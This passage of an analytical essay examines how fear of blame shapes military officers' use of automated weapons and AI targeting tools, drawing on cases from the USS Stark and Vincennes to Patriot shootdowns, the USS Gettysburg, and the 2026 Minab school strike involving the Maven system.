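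The Stark carried a Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that in automatic mode detects and shoots at incoming missiles by itself. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He was keeping a lethal decision under human control for much the same reason that advocates of such control give today.

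Switching the gun to automatic might not have saved the ship. The missiles may have come in along the edge of the gun's blind zone, in which case the captain would also have had to turn the ship. The U.S. Naval Institute mentions reports of earlier maintenance problems with the gun. Another operator had turned off the audible missile alarm on his console because it went off too easily and distracted him.

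Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who investigated for the Navy, concluded that the Stark's weapons could have protected it "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit" (Los Angeles Times, *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*). A Navy review recommended trying Brindel and Moncrief by court-martial. Admiral Frank Kelso instead gave both men non-judicial punishment, with letters of reprimand. He said that the attack had come from an unexpected source, that both officers had been heroic in saving the ship, and that trials would prolong the families' grief.

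The punishment still ended both careers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, Brindel retired one rank lower, which would cost him about $100,000 in retirement pay over his expected lifetime, and Moncrief resigned without a pension. Brindel had formally asked to retire, but Stars and Stripes (1988) described his retirement as forced. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, he accepted that the watch had shortcomings but blamed the ship's radar and electronics for the disaster. Like Sanchez of the John S. McCain, he had to answer for equipment he had not chosen.

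On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighter jets also used. American commanders had told every ship arriving in the Gulf to be ready to defend itself early, and had warned of a possible attack around the Fourth of July. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing, but sailors told Captain Will Rogers that it was descending towards them. He ordered two missiles fired, which killed all 290 people on board. Leaked findings blamed the operators for misreading good data, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

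Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, recommended no punitive action against Rogers, according to the U.S. Navy's *In Memoriam Rear Admiral William M Fogarty USN*. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also withdrew a non-punitive letter of censure to another officer. He said Iran bore a heavy responsibility for the deaths and that no one in the Navy would face discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Rogers stayed in command until 1989 and later received the Legion of Merit for his service as captain.

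Brindel was charged over his ship's lack of readiness, and he could have made it ready without shooting at anyone, so his case does not show that the Navy punishes captains for holding fire and forgives them for firing wrongly. Three days before the attack, an Iraqi jet had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. The crew challenged it by radio at 39 miles, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, loaded a missile and armed the decoys. The jet never turned towards them, and they did not fire. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that officials also faulted Brindel for leaving his subordinates in charge when he knew that an Iraqi jet was nearby.

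The two cases differed in other ways too. Rogers had minutes to decide during a battle, while Brindel's crew had an hour's warning on a quiet evening. The sailors killed on the Stark were Americans whose families could press Congress for answers, while most of the airliner's passengers were Iranian. Punishing Rogers would also have weakened the US government's claim that Iran was to blame. Some naval officers thought Rogers deserved blame. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, wrote in 1989 that the Vincennes had been too eager to fight.

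We therefore cannot tell from these two cases how the Navy would have treated two captains who differed only in whether they fired. But the Navy removed Brindel even though he had kept an automatic weapon under manual control, and it left Rogers in command of his ship after he killed 290 civilians by mistake. A captain who knew both cases and thought only of his career would have had good reason to set his Phalanx to automatic whenever an unidentified jet came close.

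### What American officers heard in 2025 and 2026

Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, has repeatedly told officers that he wants them to take more risks. In September 2025, when the Pentagon took the additional name Department of War, he promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Later that month he gathered hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, and told them he was ending "overbearing rules of engagement". In March 2026, as American forces bombed Iran, he again rejected what he called stupid rules of engagement. Rules of engagement are orders about when troops may use force. They are often stricter than international humanitarian law, so a defense secretary can loosen them without permitting war crimes.

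Hegseth's reasons come partly from his service as an infantry officer in Iraq. In *The War on Warriors* (2024), he describes a military lawyer who told his platoon not to shoot a man carrying a rocket launcher until he aimed it at them. Hegseth told his men to ignore this. He believes restrictive rules get American soldiers killed by making them hesitate. His critics reply that restraint can have a military purpose. General Stanley McChrystal, for example, limited airstrikes in Afghanistan in 2009 because he thought civilian deaths were creating new enemies.

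In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and began looking for a new one for the Navy. He said he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks", and that a small group of them had long chosen its own successors. Rosa Brooks, a law professor at Georgetown University, replied that people get rid of lawyers when they plan to break the law. The removals don't prove such a plan, but they could affect how commanders behave. A lawyer's objection gives a cautious colonel a respectable reason to refuse a strike, and lawyers who fear for their jobs may object less often.

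At Quantico, Hegseth also announced changes for inspectors general, the officials who investigate complaints about commanders. He said complaints had left officers in legal limbo and taught them to avoid mistakes instead of trying to win. He promised to end frivolous, anonymous and repeated complaints. Inspectors now have seven working days to assess whether a complaint is credible. He also did not want honest mistakes to affect officers for the rest of their careers.

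The problem he described is real, but a junior analyst who thinks her unit is approving bad targets may be too afraid to report it except anonymously. If inspectors turn her away, her commander is less likely to be held accountable, even if she is right.

How the administration treats individual officers probably matters more than its speeches. In 2019, President Trump pardoned two Army officers, one convicted of murder in Afghanistan and the other awaiting trial for murder there, after Hegseth had campaigned for them as a television host. In September 2025, American forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs, then struck it again and killed two survivors. Several former military lawyers called the second strike illegal, but the White House said Admiral Frank Bradley, who ordered it, had acted within his authority.

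In October 2025 Admiral Alvin Holsey, who headed the regional command, announced that he would retire about a year into a post that usually lasts three. News organisations reported that he had raised concerns about the boat strikes. He gave no reason in his announcement, and Hegseth publicly thanked him for his service. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether he lost the job because of his caution, but other officers may well suspect that he did.

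The criminal law still applies. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most military offences, so an officer could face trial under a later administration. Hegseth's promise to forgive honest mistakes might also cover a commander who was too careful, although he told the generals that he wanted aggressive leaders and that those who disliked his message should resign. A colonel listening to him would reasonably conclude that his career was now at less risk from a mistaken strike and at more risk from acting slowly.

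### When delay costs more than error

A commander who thinks only of his career weighs two risks when he does not know whether a target is hostile. If he holds back and it is hostile, his superiors may punish him for the harm it does. If he attacks and it is harmless, they may punish him for the deaths. Attacking is safer for his career when the probability that the target is hostile, times the chance of punishment for holding back, is greater than the probability that it is harmless, times the chance of punishment for a wrongful attack.

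Suppose, with invented numbers, that a captain has a 60 percent chance of losing his career if he fails to stop an attack and a 5 percent chance if he shoots down a harmless aircraft. Firing is then safer for his career once he thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the aircraft is hostile. If the two risks were reversed, he would want to be 92 percent sure before firing.

Holding fire is most likely to damage a commander's career more than firing when the threat is visible, the commander's own people are at risk and he had the means to stop it. The attack on the Stark met these conditions, but the one at Port Shuaiba did not, because no radar had detected the drone. Commanders who fear for their careers therefore have the strongest reason to use autonomous weapons in defence against missiles and drones, where a human who waits to be sure may have no time left to shoot.

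A colonel choosing buildings to strike is under less immediate pressure, but his superiors can still see delay more easily than error. They know every evening how far his brigade has advanced and how many targets it has struck, and they can replace him within a day, as Mattis replaced Dowdy. They may never learn that one of those targets was a family's house, especially now that the Pentagon has cut back its work on civilian harm. If they reward speed and seldom investigate strikes, he has a selfish reason to let the duty officer approve the tool's list without checking it, and even to accept scores well below 97.

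A commander has more reason to be cautious when the victims are likely to be noticed, as they were in the World Central Kitchen strikes. A colonel who remembered that case might check carefully before approving a strike near a foreign charity's warehouse, yet still approve one on the next street immediately.

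## Does fear of blame make officers reluctant to use AI?

Many officers tell researchers that they are wary of AI, particularly of weapons that strike without human approval. Fear of blame could explain this, but so could a belief that the tools work badly or that a machine should never decide to kill. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that separates these motives by varying officers' risk of punishment for using the same tool. The evidence for fear of blame is therefore sparse and indirect.

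### What American officers trust

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, has run the most relevant surveys. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw their future generals and admirals. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an invented case to estimate how much each one matters. Each officer read nine scenarios about the Army using a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in the technology from one to five. The scenarios varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated it.

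Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, which produced more than 800 ratings. Lushenko (2024) acknowledges in *Trust but verify* that they were a convenience sample, so they do not represent the American military as a whole.

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust the most. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the highest civilian toll lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The highest precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with an arrangement with some human control, and the drop was larger when the tool carried out strikes. Lushenko stresses the officers' scepticism, but their trust in even fully autonomous tools averaged 0.59, slightly above the midpoint.

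None of the nine features concerned consequences for the officer himself. Lushenko also defined trust in terms of whether a technology will perform reliably. An officer could expect a tool to work well and still refuse to use it because one error might end his career. A question about trust might not reveal that reluctance.

Two of the results relate more closely to blame. One officer wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". He seems to have worried that nobody would answer for a mistake, not that he would have to. Officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI also trusted the technology more, by 0.14. Lushenko suggests that such approval may help shield commanders from blame, but he also suggests that officers may be deferring to elected authority. The result was statistically weak, and he measured officers' opinions about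 approval rather than assigning approval at random. If his first explanation is right, fear of blame makes officers seek political cover before using AI, which is different from avoiding it.

In a separate experiment at the same two colleges, Lushenko asked officers how much they trusted a technology and whether they supported it. Trust was 18.8 percent lower than in a baseline group when AI made strategic decisions under machine supervision, and 10.5 percent lower when humans supervised it. But officers supported battlefield AI under machine supervision more than they trusted it. Lushenko thinks they may feel obliged to accept the kind of warfare their services are planning for (*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, 2023). If so, their doubts, whatever the cause, would not lead them to refuse the tools.

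In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the war college officers did, and were more willing to accept inaccurate tools that contributed most to the mission. This may be because cadets have no command to lose, as the argument from self-interest would suggest. But they have also grown up with digital technology and usually have no combat experience, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a career.

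A more recent study measured cadets' behaviour instead of their opinions. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 West Point cadets invited took part. They tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 members of the public and found that the cadets relied on the algorithm more appropriately. The only stated reward was 0.1 percent of the available course points for completing the survey, so the experiment tested the cadets' judgement without putting anything like a career at risk.

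### Why ground controllers preferred a pilot in the cockpit

In an older study, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 joint terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers, the troops who guide aircraft and other weapons onto targets from the ground. According to Jon Askonas and Colby Howard's critique in War on the Rocks, 63 percent of them preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone when both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk.

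*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) distinguishes confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use one. Fear of blame could explain why someone has confidence without trust. But the controllers gave a different reason, that they wanted pilots with "skin in the game", according to a passage quoted in another reply in War on the Rocks.

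That probably means physical danger rather than legal responsibility. A drone pilot who bombs his own side can face a court-martial just like the pilot of a crewed aircraft, but he is in no danger of being shot down. The U.S. Naval War College's *Spotlight on Professor Jacquelyn Schneider* reports that the controllers preferred crewed aircraft especially when the risk of friendly fire was high, and friendly fire could have killed them too. They may have worried about being blamed for such an accident, but the survey can't separate that worry from the fear of being killed in it.

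Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat were no more likely to prefer them than those who had not. Controllers who had spoken more often with drone crews were about twice as likely to prefer drones or to have no preference, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

Macdonald and Schneider also traced part of the preference to an engineering problem, the drone's "soda straw" view, which shows its pilot a small patch of ground in detail but little of what surrounds it. Paul Scharre, in a reply published by CNAS (2018), argued that better drones could solve many of the troops' concerns. Askonas and Howard thought controllers who had worked with drones treated them like any other aircraft, and doubted that any respondents had faced the high-risk situation in the survey. The data are also old. Macdonald and Schneider collected them in 2014 and early 2015 from a snowball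 sample, in which participants help recruit others, and the drones had human pilots.

### Officers in Finland and Britain

Finnish officers raised legal responsibility without being asked about it. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025. Of those invited, 134 (69 percent) replied, and they had typically served for ten to fifteen years. They were asked whether advanced AI could run precisely defined military operations on its own and give orders to soldiers. Many objected to letting it decide matters of human life, lethal force or legal liability, and several argued on ethical and criminal-law grounds that a human must always be responsible for lethal force.

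These answers are more striking because the officers were told to assume that there was no legal obstacle and that other NATO members had approved a similar solution. But the officers were mostly stating a principle about who ought to be responsible. Someone who privately feared prosecution might put it the same way, and it is impossible to tell the two apart from written answers. Many also said they would rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield only if the system had been well tested and they could understand how it worked. Opaque systems put them off, at least partly because their reliability was harder to judge.

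Answers to another question had changed markedly by autumn 2025. Most respondents now thought that armed forces should use AI as widely as possible, because limiting it to routine data collection would give an enemy the advantage. These were probably different students from those of 2023, so the change may partly reflect who was on the course. Finland's long border with Russia may also make its officers more afraid of being too slow than of being blamed for a machine's mistake.

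The British evidence is more limited. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), based partly on interviews with defence practitioners and legal experts, lists legal accountability among the obstacles to using AI in battlefield command, alongside technical limits and the role of private companies. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers weighed largely the same factors as the American officers he studied.

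### Judgement and conscience

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

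Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat because a machine calculates probabilities from patterns and cannot judge what a person half hidden in a window intends. He would accept autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is less to confuse them, and he thinks AI might have helped him in 2009 by flagging contradictions in the reports. An opponent could reply that a well-informed human officer still shot the wrong people. But it is hard to explain Ramos's position as self-protection, because if he had cared only about blame, he might have preferred to let a machine decide.

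Conscience could also make officers cautious. Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, argues in *Conscientious Centaurs* that people who use autonomous weapons may feel morally responsible for what the weapons do. He compares these users to an infantry commander who cannot control each Marine's shots but still feels responsible for an unlawful killing. The result can be moral injury, which is lasting psychological harm from doing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. The article is theoretical, and others, including Scharre, have suggested that soldiers would suffer less of this harm if machines did the killing. If Alexander is right, an officer might restrict a weapon even when certain that nobody would investigate.

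Some officers may simply see the decision to kill as part of their profession. One of Lushenko's respondents wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." A promise of immunity presumably would not change his mind either.

### Central Command in 2023 and 2026

Officers' behaviour may be a better guide to their motives than their survey answers. In November 2023 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of CENTCOM, said of AI that in a conflict officials would "more frequently than not put it to the side" and use it only in very select contexts where they felt certain of the risks. She cited its uneven performance, according to Focus Technica, which reposted a report from the news site Nextgov. Nothing in her reported remarks suggests that she meant risks to a commander's career, though in principle those could have been included.

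By spring 2026 the same command was using AI heavily in the war with Iran. It relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, and on Anthropic's AI model Claude to search data and flag possible targets for commanders. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led the command until 2025, said that CENTCOM had built a system that could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report from May 2026. Kurilla's successor was using the same system.

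The tools had improved. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said that Maven combined work that had required eight or nine separate systems. Kahn and colleagues report that even before the war, an Army corps using Maven with twenty people had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than two thousand. Officials have an interest in praising software they have bought, but a commander will find it hard to refuse a tool that saves even a fraction of that labour.

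The pressure had also grown, and it seems to have changed the command's habits quickly. Bloomberg reported in February 2024, about three months after Moore's remark, that algorithms had helped CENTCOM narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. A headquarters that plans to strike hundreds of targets a day cannot go back to finding them by hand without striking fewer.

The formal rules on responsibility hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons was still in force, and an official told CNN that operators and their superiors, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. If formal liability had been the main obstacle in 2023, it should still have held commanders back in 2026. Commanders may have thought they were less likely to be punished after Hegseth began telling officers to take more risks, but he took office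 almost a year after the strikes Bloomberg described. His message may have sped up a change already under way.

Better tools and a faster war therefore explain the change more convincingly than a decline in fear. Commanders may have been afraid of blame and used the software anyway, because their superiors had adopted it or because they were more afraid of falling behind. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told CNN that investigators of a mistaken strike, such as the one on the school in Minab, would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI behind it. A commander who expects that question has a reason to ask for evidence that a tool is accurate, but he can still use it.

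Officers could rely heavily on AI in Iran and still distrust weapons that pick their own targets. Maven and Claude proposed targets there, and Hegseth told senators that humans made the lethal decisions. In Lushenko's survey, officers gave their highest trust to arrangements that kept some human control.

### How to isolate fear of blame

Officers would react differently to a change in their circumstances depending on their motives, so a researcher could tell the motives apart by changing one circumstance at a time.

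| Reason for reluctance | What should make the officer more willing to use the tool |
|---|---|
| Doubt about performance | Good test results in the conditions he faces |
| Conscience | Control over the lethal choice, whether or not anyone would investigate |
| Professional identity | A role for the tool that leaves command decisions to him |
| Fear of sanction | A lower risk of punishment, even if the tool stays the same |

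Researchers could give colonels the same targeting tool, with the same error rate, legal advice and expected harm to civilians. All of them would read that a neighbouring brigade had used the tool and struck the wrong house, and that investigators found the error unforeseeable. Half would then read that the brigade's commander lost his post, and half that he kept it. If the colonels who read that he lost his post used the tool less than the others, fear of punishment would be the most likely reason. Both groups need to read about the same error because they might otherwise take the commander's removal as a sign that the tool was unreliable.

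Other groups would need to read about a commander who lost his post for being too slow, since fear of that punishment could make them use the tool more. Another version could say that a higher headquarters had approved the tool, to test whether officers relax when someone else might share the blame. The researcher should record what the colonels do with the tool, including how many targets they check by hand, as well as how much they say they trust it.

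A study of whether fear of blame makes officers reluctant to use AI would need more officers than Lushenko had, or several decisions from each. With two groups of 50 officers making one decision each, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more, assuming about half would normally use the tool. Detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 officers in each group. Giving each officer several scenarios, as Lushenko did, would reduce that number, and he could have included the commander's punishment as a tenth feature of his scenarios.

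Random assignment means that no officer has to admit to protecting himself, but a colonel filling in a questionnaire is not risking his career. Software logs from real operations would be better evidence, if they record how long operators examine each recommendation and how often they reject one. A researcher could compare those figures before and after a superior publicly removed a commander over a bad strike, or between officers awaiting a promotion board and officers who had already decided to retire. Armed forces that use systems like Maven may well hold such records, but they are unlikely to publish them.

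## Who has been blamed when automated systems failed?

The best-known theory of who is blamed when automated systems fail predicts that an officer would take the blame for a machine's mistake. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase for a human operator who is blamed for the failure of an automated system over which he had little control. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, borrowed the term from cars, whose crumple zones collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In her version, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

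### How blame reaches the nearest person

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A blocked pipe caused the reactor to shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. No gauge in the control room directly showed how much cooling water the reactor had. The operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium melted.

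Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error. The operators had made it worse, but the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers had built a control room that hid the reactor's state from the operators.

Her second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which Airbus had begun replacing on this model but not yet on this plane. The autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost the software protection that normally prevents a stall. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected its readings and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did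 so, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. French investigators listed faults in both the aircraft's feedback and the crew's response, but American news reports concentrated on the crew.

Elish attributes the pattern to a mismatch between control and responsibility. Software does most of the flying, so pilots get less practice and pay less attention. It hands control back when something unusual happens, which is when pilots most need to be practiced and alert. American aviation rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so after a crash like this one, only the pilot can officially have failed.

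Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. Operators are more likely to be blamed when a failure is sudden and public and they seem to have had a chance to stop it.

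Her evidence is mostly news coverage of accidents she picked to illustrate the idea, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how often. She also doesn't address legal liability, which did not simply follow the news coverage. After Three Mile Island, the regulator fined the utility. French judges sent Airbus and Air France to trial for involuntary manslaughter. A first court acquitted both in 2023, and the case went to appeal.

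### The Uber test driver

The theory did better in a case that was still open when Elish published. On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber's software did not recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever the software was driving. Television stations repeatedly showed a video of Vasquez looking down just before the impact. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver.

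An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. Later that year the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crash probably happened because the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was distracted by her phone, but it also faulted Uber's safety practices and the state's weak oversight. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one some months before the crash. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

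The safety driver's whole job was to watch the road and she wasn't doing it, so she was not a scapegoat in the ordinary sense. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber designed a test that depended on a single driver doing so for hours. Only she was convicted of a crime, although Uber wrote the software and cut the crew to one person.

People outside Uber investigated and charged Vasquez, whereas armed forces mostly investigate their own members. A military may want to protect a system's reputation, as Elish would expect, but it also has reasons to protect the people who used it.

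### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot air-defence system's computer sorts radar tracks into categories such as aircraft and ballistic missile. The system can recommend an engagement for a crew to approve, or fire by itself in automatic mode.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft electronically and got no valid reply, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could not easily check with a headquarters that had a wider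 view. They fired and killed the Tornado's crew, Kevin Main and David Williams.

A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the computer's criteria for this type of missile were too broad and that the crew had been trained on generic threats rather than those in Iraq. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So the crew could probably have prevented the deaths by waiting, but they would have had to distrust a warning that they were under attack.

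Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, near Karbala. The system had displayed his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution but gave no order to fire. By Scharre's account, the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready, without anyone deciding to shoot at White's aircraft.

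The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied the crews, also thought they trusted it too readily. Both mainly blamed how the Army had designed the system, trained its crews and used it. No one is publicly known to have been punished for either shootdown.

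These cases fit the theory badly. In the first, the nearest humans were the young crew who had pressed the button, but the inquiry did not treat them as the main cause. They had done what the Army had taught them to do, and blaming them would have raised the question of who had taught them. The findings also led to no known consequences for the officers responsible for the training or for the manufacturer.

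### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024 and narrowly missed a second. The ship had joined the fight against the Houthis, an Iran-backed Yemeni movement, only days before. The first jet's pilot and weapons officer watched the missile leave the ship and at first assumed it was meant for a drone. They ejected and survived.

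The Gettysburg carried the latest version of Aegis, which tracks everything in the surrounding airspace and controls the ship's weapons, according to Texas Public Radio's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025). The Vincennes had used an earlier version in 1988. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire, so the failure was one of human judgement based on a faulty electronic picture. Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that night. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had been breaking down for weeks, and the strike group had done little about it. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and observers on the ship thought every friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page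 investigation.

According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat centre and did not know that the identification equipment was faulty, but should still have recognised from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly. Investigators concluded that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team failed to help him regain it. Particle.news' *Navy Reports Fault Training, Maintenance and Leadership in USS Truman Mishaps*, a news digest, adds that investigators found his decision neither reasonable nor prudent and cited overreliance on systems.

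Other people had made that error more likely. The cruiser and its aircraft carrier, the Harry S. Truman, had been apart for nearly 60 percent of their time at sea. Government auditors cited by Texas Public Radio said that during the cruiser modernisation programme, the Navy had halved the number of required inspections and not fined contractors for poor work. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the responsibility in writing, saying he had failed to assess the total risk the strike group had built up.

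The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes Hodges's departure as an ordinary handover after nearly two years in the post. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) likewise reports that he finished his tour and transferred off the ship. Military Times reports that he was "relieved" in January 2025, but in the Navy every incoming captain "relieves" the outgoing one, so the word does not necessarily mean a dismissal. He may have received a reprimand. The Navy mentions "accountability actions" but has not named them, and it blacked out the passages on accountability in the published investigation. The pilot had described his ejection to squadron mates, and a third party posted his account on social media. Investigators attributed such leaks to the aircrew's anger at an apparent lack of accountability.

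The Truman's captain lost his command seven weeks after the shootdown, when the carrier hit a merchant ship near Port Said, Egypt. Nobody was hurt. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) covers both incidents but reports a removal for loss of confidence only for the collision. Within one deployment, then, a captain in the strike group was removed for a navigational error while another was apparently not removed for a mistaken missile launch, a contrast that the Navy's longer record also suggests. The failing equipment may have helped Hodges, because it gave his superiors something else to blame. They may also have thought it unfair to dismiss a captain for an error made under missile attack.

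### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities later gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils. Early counts were higher, with at least 168 dead in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) and at least 175 in *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026).

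Satellite images show that the error was years old. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful branch of Iran's military, on land that had once been part of the compound. According to an Amnesty International analysis that Livingstone cites, a wall between the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Eight years later, the American targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

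Most of the remaining details come from officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation and spoke to reporters anonymously. They said some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes. One logged remarks about them as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. In February 2026 the administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Staff had entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

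The same unnamed officials said that staff preparing target lists had once spent hours checking how proposed targets fitted an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Analysts, lawyers and commanders still had to review each target, but some people at CENTCOM expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why those people expected this.

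CENTCOM had also lost most of the staff who checked what else might be at a target. Hegseth's department had cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's own team went from 10 to 1, according to anonymous sources with direct knowledge. Nobody from that team reviewed the school site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and CENTCOM had chosen not to involve the team in planning. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error, though a specialist with enough time to map the civilians around the base would have had a good chance of noticing a football pitch.

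A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for supplying accurate data or spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that people who use such tools often come to believe things about them that the contract does not support.

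Palantir has a fair point. The wrong label was in the database long before anyone put it into Maven, and software that passes on a wrong label hasn't malfunctioned. Outdated data can lead to deaths even without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Planners had misidentified the building, and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

But the denial doesn't settle whether Maven contributed to the deaths. If staff checked less because they thought the software was checking, the tool changed what they did even though it worked as specified. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The only source is one unnamed person, who said the function had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that the check CENTCOM's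 staff had counted on was technically possible and that nobody had made sure it existed. It doesn't prove that Palantir was at fault, since companies often improve a product after an accident.

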